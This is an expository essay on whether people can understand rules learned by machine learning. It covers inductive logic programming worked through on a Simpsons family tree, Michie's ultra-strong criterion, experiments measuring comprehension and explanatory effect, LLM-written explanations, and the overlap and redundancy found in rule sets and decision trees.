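# Whether rules learned from data can be understood by people, and what happens when their terms are missing

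## What learned rules are and how a person reads them

Rule learning is the part of machine learning in which an algorithm turns examples into explicit statements, such as if-then rules, small logic programs or equations. A learned rule usually fits on a page, in symbols that a reader can look up, whereas a neural network trained on the same examples is a large set of numerical weights from which it is hard to tell what the network will do. Researchers therefore often call rule-learning systems interpretable by construction, meaning that their output needs no further explanation. Cropper, Dumančić and colleagues (2021) claim in *Inductive logic programming at 30* that, because logic resembles natural language, "logic programs can be easily read by humans".

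The hope that people could understand rules learned from data is about as old as machine learning. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces it to Meta-DENDRAL, a Stanford program that learned rules for interpreting mass spectra, and to BACON, which found equations that fitted tables of measurements. By 1982, in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, the British AI researcher Donald Michie was treating intelligibility to the user as a further aim of the field, alongside accuracy, quantity, cost and speed. A person who understands what a system has learned can correct it, learn from it or decline to use it. But a person can read a rule without understanding it, and whether they understand it depends a good deal on the words it uses.

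### A rule learned from a family tree

Suppose a program has to learn what a grandparent is. It starts from a family tree, in the form of facts about two relations, mother and father. Logic programmers write "Abe is the father of Homer" as `father(abe,homer)`. The word before the bracket is a predicate, a symbol for a property or relation that is true or false of given objects, and the names inside the bracket are the objects. A survey, *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021), borrows six people from the television cartoon *The Simpsons* for this purpose. Two more grandparents from the cartoon, Mona and Clancy, make eight:

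```
father(abe,homer).         mother(mona,homer).
father(clancy,marge).      mother(jacqueline,marge).
father(homer,bart).        mother(marge,bart).
father(homer,lisa).        mother(marge,lisa).
```

The program also receives examples. Four people are each a grandparent of both Bart and Lisa, which gives eight positive examples. The other 56 of the 64 possible ordered pairs, such as Homer and Lisa or Lisa and Abe, are negative examples.

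One common kind of learner works from the general to the particular. It begins with a rule that has no conditions, by which everybody is everybody's grandparent, and then adds conditions. On this tree the bare rule covers all 64 pairs. Add the condition that X is the mother of someone, and 24 pairs remain, only four of them correct. Add that this someone is the mother of Y, and the rule covers just Jacqueline with Bart and Jacqueline with Lisa, both correct. The learner keeps that rule, sets those two examples aside and starts again on the other six. After four rounds it has this:

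```
grandparent(X,Y) :- mother(X,Z), mother(Z,Y).
grandparent(X,Y) :- mother(X,Z), father(Z,Y).
grandparent(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), mother(Z,Y).
grandparent(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), father(Z,Y).
```

Each line is a clause. The sign `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and a capital letter stands for any person. The top line means that X is a grandparent of Y if X is the mother of some Z and Z is the mother of Y. The example is still a standard exercise. The learner in *ANDRE* (2026), which combines neural training with logic, produces the same four clauses from data about a different family.

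Hardly anyone would explain grandparents that way. A grandparent is a parent of a parent, and the four clauses are long-winded because the learner had no predicate for parent. With one, the definition becomes:

```
grandparent(X,Y) :- parent(X,Z), parent(Z,Y).
parent(X,Y) :- mother(X,Y).
parent(X,Y) :- father(X,Y).
```

In *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, a longer introduction to the field, Cropper and Dumančić (2020) count 12 literals in the four-clause program and seven in the three-clause program. A literal is one predicate with its arguments. If parent is already among the predicates that the learner starts with, the top line is enough by itself. Parent is an intermediate concept here, standing between the raw facts and the conclusion it helps to define. Without it, longer chains require more clauses, and great-grandparent needs eight in terms of mother and father alone.

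In the original six-person tree, without Mona and Clancy, every link from grandparent to grandchild runs through two fathers or two mothers. A learner can therefore stop at two clauses, which cover all the examples but don't count a father's mother as a grandparent. Anyone who reads the clauses will notice the gap, which they couldn't do with a table of weights. This example shows readable rules at their most useful, but catching the mistake depends on already knowing what mothers, fathers and grandparents are.

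### The task in general

Learning of this kind goes by the name of inductive logic programming (ILP). Cropper and Dumančić define its most common version by three sets, B, E⁺ and E⁻. B is the background knowledge, the predicates and facts that the learner has before it sees any examples; here it is the family tree. E⁺ holds the positive examples and E⁻ the negative ones. The learner has to find a hypothesis H, a set of clauses, such that

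- for every e in E⁺, B ∪ H ⊨ e
- for every e in E⁻, B ∪ H ⊭ e

The sign ∪ combines two sets, ⊨ means "entails", and ⊭ means "does not entail". If the background knowledge and the hypothesis together entail e, then e must be true whenever they are. A hypothesis that entails every positive example is complete, and one that entails no negative example is consistent. The mother-of-a-mother clause alone is consistent but incomplete, because it misses Abe. ILP usually adds a closed-world assumption, which treats anything the facts and rules don't establish as false. Under this assumption, if `mother(mona,homer)` is missing from the tree, Mona no longer counts as a grandparent, even if the rule is correct.

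Real data contain errors, so most systems look for a hypothesis that entails many positive examples and few negative ones. Aleph, a widely used ILP system, by default scores a clause by subtracting the number of negative examples it entails from the number of positive ones. The mother-of-a-mother clause would score 2, while the half-finished rule "X is a grandparent of Y if X is anyone's mother" would score 4 minus 20, or −16.

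This definition does not require that a person can understand the program. The four-clause and three-clause programs entail the same facts about grandparents, so each solves the task. Most systems favour short hypotheses, but they measure length in clauses, literals or bits, which may not reflect how hard a hypothesis is for a person to understand. Names do not affect the solution, since replacing `parent` with `inv` throughout leaves every conclusion about grandparents unchanged.

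Learned rules take several forms besides logic programs. A decision tree is a branching series of tests, such as "does X have a child?", in which each answer leads to another test or to a verdict. A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies settles the case, so the fifth rule is used only when the first four do not apply. A rule set has no order, so a reader can read each rule on its own. A fitted equation expresses one numerical quantity in terms of others, and the search for such an equation is called symbolic regression. According to King, BACON looked for ratios, products and differences that stay constant, such as the product of pressure and volume for a gas at a fixed temperature. All of these forms draw on a vocabulary, which is the set of predicates, features or variables that the learner may use. In most systems, a person chooses this vocabulary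 in advance.

### Two readings of one clause

A clause can be read as both a statement and an instruction. *The Early Years of Logic Programming* (Kowalski, 1988), a memoir by one of the field's founders, treats this dual reading as central to logic programming. In the declarative reading, "A if B" states that A is true whenever B is. In the procedural reading, the same words are an instruction, "to show A, show B". They can also be an instruction in the other direction, "given B, assert A", which a reader would follow by starting from the family tree and writing down every grandparent in it.

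To check whether Clancy is a grandparent of Bart with the four-clause program, a reader can skip the two clauses that begin with `mother(X,Z)`, since Clancy is nobody's mother. The next clause requires someone whose father is Clancy, which gives Marge, and then requires Marge to be Bart's mother. She is, so the answer is yes. The three-clause program has less text to remember, but it takes a little more work because the reader has to use the definition of parent twice, once for Clancy and once for Marge. Michie thought that both memory and work matter, and *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes his "human window" as the class of programs whose balance of storage and computation suits human understanding.

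In pure logic, the order of clauses does not affect what is true, so a person can read a program declaratively, as a list of true statements. This reading can be wrong for programs in Prolog, the best-known logic programming language. Cropper and Dumančić point out that the order of clauses affects a Prolog program's results, and that features such as the cut, a command to stop looking for alternatives, require the reader to follow the program's execution as well.

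Both readings fail if the reader doesn't know what the predicates mean. Cropper and Dumančić reproduce a rule from a 1992 ILP study of drug design by King and colleagues. It says that drug A is more active than drug B if B has no substitutions at positions 4 and 5 and the chemical group at its position 3 has a flexibility above 6, while the group at A's position 3 has a polarisability of 1, a hydrogen-donor value of 0 and less flexibility than B's. The grammar is no harder than that of the grandparent clauses. A medicinal chemist can ask whether the rule makes sense and apply it to a compound that nobody has tabulated. A reader without chemistry can only apply it mechanically, to compounds in a table of values that someone else has supplied. Even `father(abe,homer)` depends on a convention, since the notation doesn't show which of the two is the father.

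### Why "symbolic" does not imply "understood"

In 1988, Michie proposed three increasingly demanding criteria for learning systems. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) restates them. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it receives more data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also express what it has learned in symbolic form. To meet the ultra-strong criterion, it must also convey its hypotheses so well that the user understands them and their consequences, and performs better than someone who has studied only the training data.

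Nearly every modern system passes the weak test, and any rule learner also passes the strong one because of the format of its output. Only the ultra-strong criterion requires testing readers, and a clear rule can fail it if people do just as well with the examples alone. Most people shown the eight grandparent pairs on the Simpson tree would probably work out the relation unaided, so the rule would teach them nothing. Evidence for ultra-strong learning has to come from concepts that people fail to learn from the examples but can apply once they have the rule, and it needs a formal measure of comprehension.

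A rule can also leave its readers worse off. Ai (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, gave people symbolic theories that a machine had learned for simple two-person games. Compared with people who learned alone, those given a theory within a "cognitive window", a limit on the mental demands of learning from it, performed significantly better, while those given a theory outside the window performed significantly worse. Both kinds of theory satisfied the strong criterion because they were symbolic.

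A smaller piece of evidence comes from ILP's own advocates. Cropper and Dumančić repeat the claim that people can easily read logic programs, yet they call one learned program, a correct decoder for a simple letter-shifting cipher, "long and difficult to read". They suggest a shorter program that uses a more abstract building block and an invented predicate. This helps a reader who knows the building block and can tell what the invented predicate stands for. Their table comparing ILP with statistical learning lists ILP's explainability as "possible", which seems about right.

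### Three ways in which a term can be missing

If understanding a rule depends on its terms, a reader may not understand it because a necessary concept is missing. The concept may be absent from the vocabulary, or it may be present but have no meaningful name or a name that does not fit its content.

Sometimes a missing term only makes rules longer. A learner without the term *parent* could still express the same rules, because *parent* can be defined using *mother* and *father*. Other missing terms cannot be defined from the ones that remain. In *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017), a learner called ∂ILP had to find the relation *husband-of* from facts about fathers, daughters and brothers, with no predicate for marriage. One of its solutions was that X is the husband of Y if X is the father of a daughter of Y. This definition is wrong because it excludes every husband without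 a daughter and includes fathers who never married. A longer rule using the same terms could not correct it, because facts about fathers, daughters and brothers do not determine who is married to whom.

Some learners can make up for a missing predicate by inventing one of their own, a step known as predicate invention. The new predicate often has no meaningful name. Given only mother and father, ∂ILP found the compact definition of grandparent, but it used `pred1` where a person would write "parent". The researchers identified `pred1` as the parent-of relation themselves, which was easy because its definition has two lines and "parent" is an ordinary word. A reader would have no obvious way to interpret an invented predicate that had a longer definition or that ordinary language had no word for.

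A wrong name is harder to notice, because the rule still reads well. Suppose someone looks at `pred1` and labels it `ancestor`. The program's answers do not change at all. But a reader who sees

```
grandparent(X,Y) :- ancestor(X,Z), ancestor(Z,Y).
```

and is asked about Bart's great-grandmother will say that she is his grandparent, since she is an ancestor of Marge and Marge is an ancestor of Bart. The program gives the opposite answer. A careful reader could still catch the error by checking how the program defines `ancestor`. The bottom level of the vocabulary allows no such check, because there the predicates have facts and no definitions. If a parish register lists the head of each household under "father", stepfathers and uncles included, then `father(X,Y)` means "head of Y's household" in every rule that anyone learns from it, and the rules look exactly as they would if the name were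 right.

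## How to measure whether people understand a learned rule

Schools test reading by giving a child a short passage and asking questions about it, some of which require working out what the passage implies. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) adapted this test to logic programs. Instead of a passage, the reader gets a program, such as the definition of grandparent, and a few facts, such as that John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother. The reader then has to work out whether John is Harry's grandparent. Muggleton and colleagues found no earlier attempt to show that a learning system met Michie's ultra-strong criterion. They thought the main obstacle was that nobody had defined comprehension in a way that an experiment could measure.

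### Comprehensibility and related measures

The comprehensibility of a program P for a group of people S, written C(S,P), is the mean accuracy with which members of S use P to classify new cases. They study P briefly beforehand and can't look at it again while classifying. The same program can have different values for different groups. If three readers classify 90%, 70% and 50% of the new cases correctly, C(S,P) is 0.7 for that group.

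The definition uses new cases drawn at random, so a person can score well without understanding the rule. On the Simpson family tree, where 56 of the 64 pairs are negative, someone who always answered "no" would get 87.5% of the pairs right without reading the program. An experimenter can balance the positive and negative questions, or compare the person's score with the score expected from guessing.

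Muggleton and colleagues add four other measures:

- Inspection time, T(S,P), is the mean time that people spend studying the program before they apply it.
- Predicate recognition, R(S,p), is the mean proportion of times that people give a predicate p its correct ordinary name when they see its definition under a meaningless one.
- Naming time, N(S,p), is the mean time that people study the program before they offer a name for p.
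- Textual complexity, Sz(P), is the number of times that predicate symbols, function symbols and variables occur in the program.

Predicate recognition depends on the distinction between public and private predicates. A predicate is public for a group if every member already has it as background knowledge, and private otherwise. *Parent* is public for almost any group of adults, so people who see `pred1` defined as "mother or father" have a good chance of recognising it. *Polarisability* is public for chemists but not for a jury.

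Textual complexity can be calculated without testing readers. The four-clause definition of grandparent scores 36, and the three-clause version with `parent` scores 21. For great-grandparent, the same change cuts the score from 96 to 24. But the score stays the same if `parent` is renamed `pred1`, so it does not reflect the loss of a familiar word. It also does not reflect the difficulty of recursion, in which a definition refers to itself. For example, an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor. This program is short, but Muggleton and colleagues class it as mentally demanding.

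Researchers hoped to use the time people spend on a program as a measure of comprehension, since time is easier to record and people should take longer over a program they don't understand. In their experiment with family trees, people who took longer did tend to score lower, but the correlation of −0.38 is too weak for time to replace questions that test comprehension.

Testers must also decide whether to mark answers against the learned rule or against the concept it was meant to capture. The two-clause program from the original Simpson tree misses a father's mother, so a reader who understands it perfectly will deny that Mona is Bart's grandparent. That answer is false, but it matches the program, and comprehensibility concerns the program. Yet when Muggleton and colleagues define how much a machine helps people to learn, they draw the new cases from the domain of the hidden concept that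 the machine was trying to learn. The two standards agree as long as the learned rule is correct, and Muggleton and colleagues note that people can be expected to improve only if the machine has learned well. For checking what a system has learned, a reader who can also predict its mistakes is more useful.

### The explanatory effect

A high comprehensibility score does not by itself meet the ultra-strong criterion. In the study of two-person games, Ai defined a measure that subtracts what people can learn by themselves:

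E_ex = C_ex − C

The explanatory effect of a learned rule, E_ex, is C_ex − C. C_ex is people's mean accuracy on new cases after they briefly study an explanation based on M(E), the rule that the learning algorithm M produced from the set of examples E. C is their mean accuracy after studying the examples alone. The explanation is beneficial if E_ex is above zero and harmful if it is below.

Suppose 60 people study the same dozen examples, and half of them also see the learned rule. If those with the rule then classify 78% of new cases correctly and the others 60%, the explanatory effect is 0.78 − 0.60 = +0.18. If those with the rule classify only 51% correctly, the effect is −0.09, and the rule has made them less accurate. If both groups reach 95%, the effect is zero, even if everyone who saw the rule understood it completely.

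The literal definition counts any difference above zero as a benefit, but small differences arise by chance. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between two groups of 30 has a standard error of about 0.05, so a measured effect of +0.05 would be weak evidence of a benefit. A claim of ultra-strong learning therefore needs a statistical test as well as a positive difference.

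The phrase "an explanation based on M(E)" also allows the rule to be presented in different ways, such as the clauses themselves, an English paraphrase or a picture. A poor result can then come from the rule or from how someone presented it, and the formula cannot separate the two.

### The fictitious chemistry experiment

In December 2016, Muggleton and colleagues tested 43 cognitive science undergraduates at the University of Osnabrück on an unfamiliar concept. The researchers expected people to miss the concept in the examples but to be able to apply it once they had the rule. The students knew Prolog and logic well but had not studied ILP. The material was invented to look like chemistry and consisted of observations, positive and negative test results, and a target concept called *exothermic*. The observations had exactly the structure of a family tree with the kinship words removed,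 and *exothermic* corresponded to the grandparent relation. An ILP system called Metagol had used the test results to learn four rules that define the concept.

The experimenters randomly split the students into groups of 22 and 21. The first group saw the observations and test results without the rules, then had to describe the concept in Prolog or in ordinary language. Next they took a seven-question test. Five questions asked whether the relation held between two given items, and two asked which items would satisfy it. They then saw Metagol's rules and took a second test of the same form. The second group spent the opening period on an unrelated task, so that they would be equally tired, and then went straight to the rules and the test.

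Of the 22 students who had to find the rule, 13 tried to write one down, 11 of them in Prolog, and one succeeded. The others' rules were often too narrow, missing some positive examples, or too broad, covering some negative ones. Muggleton and colleagues left the successful student out of the score comparison because that student had full marks on both tests and could not improve.

| Group | Mean score before seeing the rules (out of 7) | Mean score after seeing the rules (out of 7) |
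|---|---|---|
| Tried to find the rule first (21 students) | 1.76 | 5.24 |
| Saw the rules straight away (21 students) | not tested | 4.33 |

The rise from 1.76 to 5.24, or from 25% to 75% of the marks, is statistically significant (p < 0.001) and gives an explanatory effect of +0.50 within the same students. Some of that could come from practice, because they had already worked on the material and taken one test. The group that saw the rules straight away had no such practice and scored 4.33, or 62%. Comparing that with the unaided 25% gives a more cautious effect of +0.37, which is still large. The difference between 5.24 and 4.33 was not statistically significant (p = 0.119), so the experiment does not establish that struggling with the examples first makes the rules easier to use.

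The unaided score is below the 2.5 or so points that students should earn just by guessing on the five yes-or-no questions. Many students probably declined to guess, and a test that forced them to choose would probably have shown a smaller gain. Leaving out the successful student affects the result much less. With that student included, the averages would be about 2.0 before the rules and 5.3 after.

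Muggleton and colleagues call the result the first demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning. It shows that a concept can be hard to find in examples but easy to apply from a rule. It is unclear how far this extends. The students could read Prolog, unlike most people who might have to rely on a learned rule. The concept was one small relation, the data contained no errors, and the students already knew the relation under another name. A student who noticed the resemblance to grandparents could have answered the questions by thinking about families.

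It is also unclear how much the students had to remember. The definition of comprehensibility requires them to work without seeing the program again. But in the family-tree experiment, the program appeared again on the page with the opening question, and Muggleton and colleagues do not report whether Metagol's rules stayed on the screen during the chemistry test. The test measures whether people can follow the rules and, if the rules are hidden, whether they can remember them. An auditor with a printout only needs to follow the rules, but a student who is supposed to learn from the machine must also remember them.

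### A trial of explanations written by language models

Few people read Prolog, so later experiments turned learned programs into English. Experts wrote sentence templates by hand for each new subject, which takes time and does not scale to larger programs. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the translation with large language models and tested the results on people.

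Their task was to find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit, where a gate is a junction that should pass current on to a lightbulb. A person can connect extra power at a chosen point. If the bulb comes on, the fault lies before that point, and if it stays dark, the fault lies elsewhere. The best test is the one that splits the suspects most evenly. If p is the smaller group's share of the suspects, the information that the test is expected to yield, in bits, is

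H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With eight suspects, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information. A split of two and six gives 0.81 bits, and a split of one and seven gives 0.54. Ai and colleagues scored each choice by the information it gave, rescaled so that the best test available in a circuit scored 1 and a useless one scored 0. The explanatory effect is then the difference in mean scores instead of in the proportion of correct answers.

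First, an ILP system called Hopper learned five predicates in turn, each from a single circuit. The earliest, `exclusively_powers`, picks out gates whose current can reach the bulb only through a given point. Later predicates use it to divide the gates into two groups, count them, find the most balanced division and name the best test. Two language models trained on computer code then described the programs in plain English, and a third model combined their descriptions into one explanation for people without a technical background. Three language models scored the candidate explanations. The researchers read the top quarter and chose one for each of three lessons, putting technical correctness ahead of the scores.

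The judges generally gave the pipeline's explanations higher scores than those a single language model wrote directly from the programs. They also scored the pipeline's explanations above the hand-written templates from earlier studies of games and sorting, although those templates had helped people to learn.

Ai and colleagues recruited 150 people online and excluded six for taking too long. Of the remaining 144, 40 learned by themselves, 62 received the pipeline's explanations and 42 received short explanations by experts. All practised on circuits and saw whether their answers were right. The two groups with explanations also saw the relevant parts of the circuit highlighted. Everybody then chose tests in 15 new problems. Five involved circuits, and the other ten required the same strategy in a new setting, five with blocked water pipes and five with finding a number in an ordered list.

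The researchers had registered their main analysis in advance, so they could not choose a comparison after seeing the data. It showed no significant difference among the three groups for circuits (p = 0.32), water pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). Neither the language models' explanations nor the experts' met the ultra-strong criterion on this planned test. With only 40 to 62 people per group, the trial could easily have missed a small benefit, so it does not rule one out. The language models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may explain better.

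Ai and colleagues then looked for patterns they had not planned to test. They split people by their performance on the first problem into a stronger group of 56 and a weaker group of 88. In the stronger group, people who had the experts' explanations did better on circuits than those who learned alone (p = 0.046) and those who had the pipeline's explanations (p = 0.038). The differences were large, at about one standard deviation. People who had the pipeline's explanations did no better than those who had none (p = 0.75).

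This finding is a reason to run another trial, but not much more. The 56 stronger starters averaged fewer than 20 per condition, and when estimates from such small groups reach significance, they tend to look large. In the other domains, a benefit appeared only after further subdivision, and if a sample is divided in enough ways, some division will favour the experts by chance. For lists, the benefit appeared among stronger starters who spent longer reading, while for water pipes it was borderline and appeared only on difficult problems, among stronger starters who read quickly.

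### Why the judges' scores did not predict learning

The language-model judges were told to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and they could also penalise overly technical writing. None of these criteria measures whether reading the explanation takes more effort than solving the problem, and two of them, depth and level of detail, tend to favour longer explanations.

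In the lesson on choosing a test, the experts took 38 words to say that the best test is the one whose two groups are most nearly equal, which means the one whose smaller group is largest. The pipeline's text takes about 300 words. It introduces a Test Point Evaluator, a Circuit Divider, a Group Size Calculator and an Optimal Test Finder, then gives a five-step procedure for using them, with the same rule under the fourth step. A judge that scores the text as a document will find it well organised and thorough, but a person with a circuit in front of them has to find the one sentence they need. Ai and colleagues attribute the gap between ratings and learning to this mismatch between the complexity of the text and the difficulty of the task. This explanation fits the earlier finding that people learn worse from theories outside their cognitive window, but it remains an interpretation because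 the trial did not vary length separately from authorship.

The judges also missed errors. One explanation, which a language model wrote without the pipeline, relied on readers counting the gates before and after each point on the path to the bulb, a method that fails in circuits with branches. The three judges still scored the explanation 8, 6 and 9. Ai and colleagues caught this error and kept the explanation out of the trial.

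A similar error seems to have reached the participants. Both texts describe how to divide the gates for a test at some point. The experts' text describes collecting the gates whose current must pass through that point, which lie before it. The pipeline's text describes collecting the gates that draw power only from that point, which lie after it. On a single line of gates, both methods divide the gates in the same place. But if a second branch joins before the bulb, a reader of the pipeline's text would keep suspecting gates that a successful test had cleared. The researchers chose this text because they thought it described the strategy correctly. The language models had seen the original predicate names when they produced it, but the name `exclusively_powers` does not show which of its two arguments supplies the other. Some of the pipeline's failure may therefore come from a mistranslated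 rule rather than from poor style.

A language model's rating is therefore a poor substitute for a test with people. The judges scored each text by itself, with an expert's model answer for reference, so they didn't measure what a reader could do afterwards, which is what learning depends on. The ratings may still help to discard bad drafts, which is how Ai and colleagues used them.

### Applying a rule, stating it and rating its clarity

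Human ratings are an imperfect measure of whether people understand a rule. An experimenter can also ask people to apply the rule to new cases or state it in words, and the three measures may not agree. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected all three from the same 200 people in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*.

Participants saw wavy curves, each of which a simulated AI had placed in class A or class B. The rule depended on one spot in the curve, which had a peak for class A or a valley for class B. The rest of the curve was random. A coloured overlay marked the spot that had decided the classification but did not show what to look for there. Participants predicted the class of 20 curves with feedback and then of another 20 without it. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the AI used, and rated statements about the explanations and their own understanding. For some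 groups, the researchers shifted the overlay so that it covered only part of the correct region.

Among the 51 people whose overlays were fully correct, 23 predicted at least 80% of the test cases. Only 12 of these 23 named the peaks and valleys. Nine described something else, such as an overall trend, and two reported no pattern, so almost half of the good predictors could not say what they were predicting from. By contrast, 12 of the 14 people who stated the rule correctly also predicted well.

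Ratings were less informative than accuracy. With fully correct overlays, 59% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked. When the overlays covered only 70% or 55% of the right region, average accuracy fell to 54% and 52.5% respectively, barely better than guessing, yet 40% and 37% of people still agreed. Across all conditions, no rating correlated with accuracy above 0.24, while the ratings correlated with one another at 0.65 or more. People who rated one aspect of the explanations highly tended to rate the others highly too, whether or not the explanations had helped them.

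Baer and colleagues treat the results on stated rules and ratings as exploratory. Unlike readers of a learned rule, their participants had to infer the rule from the overlays. Some may have had the right idea but lacked the words for it, since the shape of an abstract curve is hard to describe. Two coders sorted the answers independently and agreed on 86.5% of them before discussion. A few of the 23 could therefore be misclassified, but it would take many such errors to remove the gap.

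Asking people to apply a learned rule is still the best way to compare groups, because the answers are right or wrong and the experimenter can set the same questions to people who never saw the rule. But a person can apply a rule without attaching any meaning to it. The chemistry experiment depended on this. There was no real chemistry behind *exothermic*, and the students still scored 5.24 by following the pattern of the clauses. They understood the program by the definition of comprehensibility, but the test could not measure whether they would have noticed that a rule was chemically absurd.

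Asking people to state a rule gets closer to that, but a reader who has the rule on paper can copy it out. The question must then require something that isn't in the text, such as an ordinary name for an unnamed predicate, which predicate recognition measures, or a reason for a particular decision. In the game study, Ai graded players' accounts of their moves from 0 to 4. "This move gives me a pair" earned 1 because it mentions one relevant concept. A 3 required all the concepts in the right order, and a 4 also required the causes, for example that the move makes two pairs and blocks the opponent, who can then stop only one of them. This grading takes judgement and favours people who write well.

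Ratings are easy to collect and can show, for instance, whether people will put up with a format. They are the weakest of the three measures as evidence of understanding, and they seem to fail when a warning would be most useful. In the study by Baer and colleagues, ratings tracked accuracy to some degree when the overlays were fully correct, but mostly stopped doing so when the overlays were partly wrong.

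### A standard for AI scientists

King argues that the ultra-strong criterion should apply to AI scientists, systems that form hypotheses, run experiments and revise their conclusions. He writes that an explanation from such a system should improve what human scientists can do and "not merely sound fluent". He proposes testing whether scientists can use a machine's discovery to make correct predictions, design experiments or solve problems they could not solve before. In his view, establishing that the discovery is correct takes experiment, observation or formal proof, and review by another language model is not enough.

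The failure of the language-model judges supports King's choice of test. The evidence that a machine can pass it is much weaker. King cites work by Muggleton and colleagues in which students learned a relation that can be written in four short clauses. A comparable trial of a scientific discovery would need a control group of scientists who studied the same data without the machine's explanation, and few fields could spare enough specialists for both groups.

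The ultra-strong criterion is also in tension with another of his hopes, that AI scientists will investigate systems too complicated for unaided human science. Some of what they find may be correct but too long or too strange for any person to use, and so would fail the criterion. King avoids part of this difficulty by asking evaluators to report correctness, explanatory depth and communication separately, so a true result that nobody can follow would score well on correctness and badly on the other two.

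## How length, form and plausibility affect the reading of rules

A reader can know every term in a rule and still misunderstand the rule. Some rules are long only because the vocabulary lacks a concept. Even with a full vocabulary, rules can depend on one another in ways that are easy to miss, or contain conditions that make no difference. People also believe some rules more readily than others, and the features that make a rule convincing don't always help people apply it correctly.

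### Rule lists and rule sets

Suppose a lender's software has learned this rule list from past loans:

1. If the applicant missed a payment last year, refuse.
2. If the applicant earns more than 50,000, approve.
3. If the applicant is self-employed, refuse.
4. Otherwise, approve.

Someone who looks only at rule 3 will expect a refusal for a self-employed applicant who earns 60,000 and has never missed a payment. In fact she gets her loan at rule 2, because the first rule that applies settles the case. The full condition of rule 3 is therefore "no missed payment, an income of 50,000 or less, and self-employed". If A₁ is the condition of rule 1, A₂ that of rule 2 and so on, rule k applies when

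not A₁, and not A₂, and … and not Aₖ₋₁, and Aₖ

The full condition soon becomes unmanageable. A rule with three conditions fails if any one of them is false, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to pick one false condition from each of the nine rules before rule 10. A complete statement of rule 10 has to allow for all of these combinations. It is still easy to decide a single case, but hard to understand what rule 10 means by itself.

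Unordered rule sets avoid this difficulty, and Lakkaraju and colleagues argued in 2016 that this makes them easier to interpret than lists. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim recount this argument in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2019) and note that Lakkaraju and colleagues' learning method rewards sets with few rules, few conditions and little overlap.

Rules that overlap can conflict. Suppose one rule approves anyone who earns more than 50,000 and another refuses anyone under 25. A 23-year-old who earns 60,000 satisfies both. The outcome then depends on a tie-breaking method, such as a vote among the rules, which someone who reads only the rules won't see. The four grandparent clauses can overlap without conflict because they all have the same conclusion.

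### Overlap and redundant conditions

In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) define negative overlap as two rules making different predictions when some possible case satisfies both. They look for it with a solver, a program that searches for a case meeting both sets of conditions. They also give the solver constraints on which cases are possible, for instance that nobody without a job has a salary above 50,000.

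They also look for redundant conditions, whose removal would not change which cases the rules for each prediction cover. Other conditions in the same rule can make a condition redundant. If a rule requires a salary and an age over 10, and only people of 18 or older have salaries, the age condition excludes nobody. Another rule can also make a condition redundant. Suppose one rule approves salaried tenants, another approves salaried owners, and every applicant is either a tenant or an owner. Anyone who sees only the rule for tenants will think that renting counts in an applicant's favour, when any salaried applicant qualifies.

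Both faults affect whether a reader can explain a decision from the rule that produced it. Siala and colleagues use "explanation" to mean a minimal set of facts about a case that guarantees the prediction, whatever the other facts are. They prove that when rules test for particular values, have no negative overlap and contain no redundant conditions, the features in the rule that applied are such an explanation, so a person can read it directly from the rule. With negative overlap, the guarantee fails, because an income of 60,000 doesn't ensure approval if the applicant might be 23. With redundancy, the explanation includes facts that made no difference. They also cite an earlier proof that finding such an explanation for a rule list is NP-hard, which means that no known method is quick for every large list.

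Siala and colleagues then examined the rule sets that widely used software learns from public datasets, allowing an hour for each model. In rule sets from Orange, a data-mining toolkit, about 50% of the pairs of rules with different predictions overlapped on average. The figure for Boomer was 99%. Boomer uses boosting, which relies on overlap to combine many weak rules into one strong predictor, so its rules are not suited to being read one at a time.

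Decision trees have no overlap, because each case follows exactly one path to a verdict, but they had far more redundant conditions. Of 196 classification trees from scikit-learn, a standard Python library, 175 had at least one condition that other paths made redundant, and the analysis ran out of time on 21, apparently all the rest. On average, a third of the conditions in those 175 trees were redundant in this way, although deleting one can make another necessary. Software from Interpretable AI, which searches for an optimal tree, produced fewer such conditions. They appeared in 135 of its 177 classification trees and made up 10% of the conditions in those trees.

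The overlap figures may greatly overstate how often rules conflict on actual cases. The constraints in these experiments each concern a single feature, so they exclude a length that is both 17 and above 30, but not a ten-year-old with a salary. Two rules about different features will therefore usually count as overlapping, even if no real case satisfies both. The 50% for Orange is better read as the share of rule pairs for which a reader can't rule out a conflict by comparing the conditions.

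Short rules that explain another model's decisions can also conflict. Siala and colleagues tested Anchors, a tool that gives such a rule for each prediction, on 12 combinations of dataset and model. They found negative overlap in all 12, at rates from 0.25% to 9.38% of pairs.

### Whether shorter rules are easier to use

Learning algorithms usually favor short rules, which helps them avoid fitting quirks of the training examples that won't recur in new cases. Researchers often assume that short rules are also easier for people to understand, and some report the number of rules and conditions as a measure of interpretability. Fürnkranz and colleagues quote Michael Pazzani's 2000 complaint that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible.

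In a 2011 comparison of decision tables, trees and rules, Huysmans and colleagues were among the first to test the assumption that smaller models are easier to understand. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, people answered less accurately, more slowly and with less confidence as the models grew. Huysmans and colleagues concluded that models beyond a certain complexity have limited practical use, but they did not report whether participants knew anything about the subject of the data. The relationship between size and difficulty was also weaker in parts of their study. In 2016, Piltaver and colleagues found a clear relationship between the two in decision trees.

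Other studies suggest the opposite. In 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students which of two models was easier to understand. The students favoured the larger models for data on labour contracts, which they were expected to know something about, and the smaller ones for data on fitting contact lenses. In 1993, Igor Kononenko found that medical experts rejected rules from a decision tree as too short. The doctors preferred a method that listed every attribute of the patient with a weight for or against the diagnosis.

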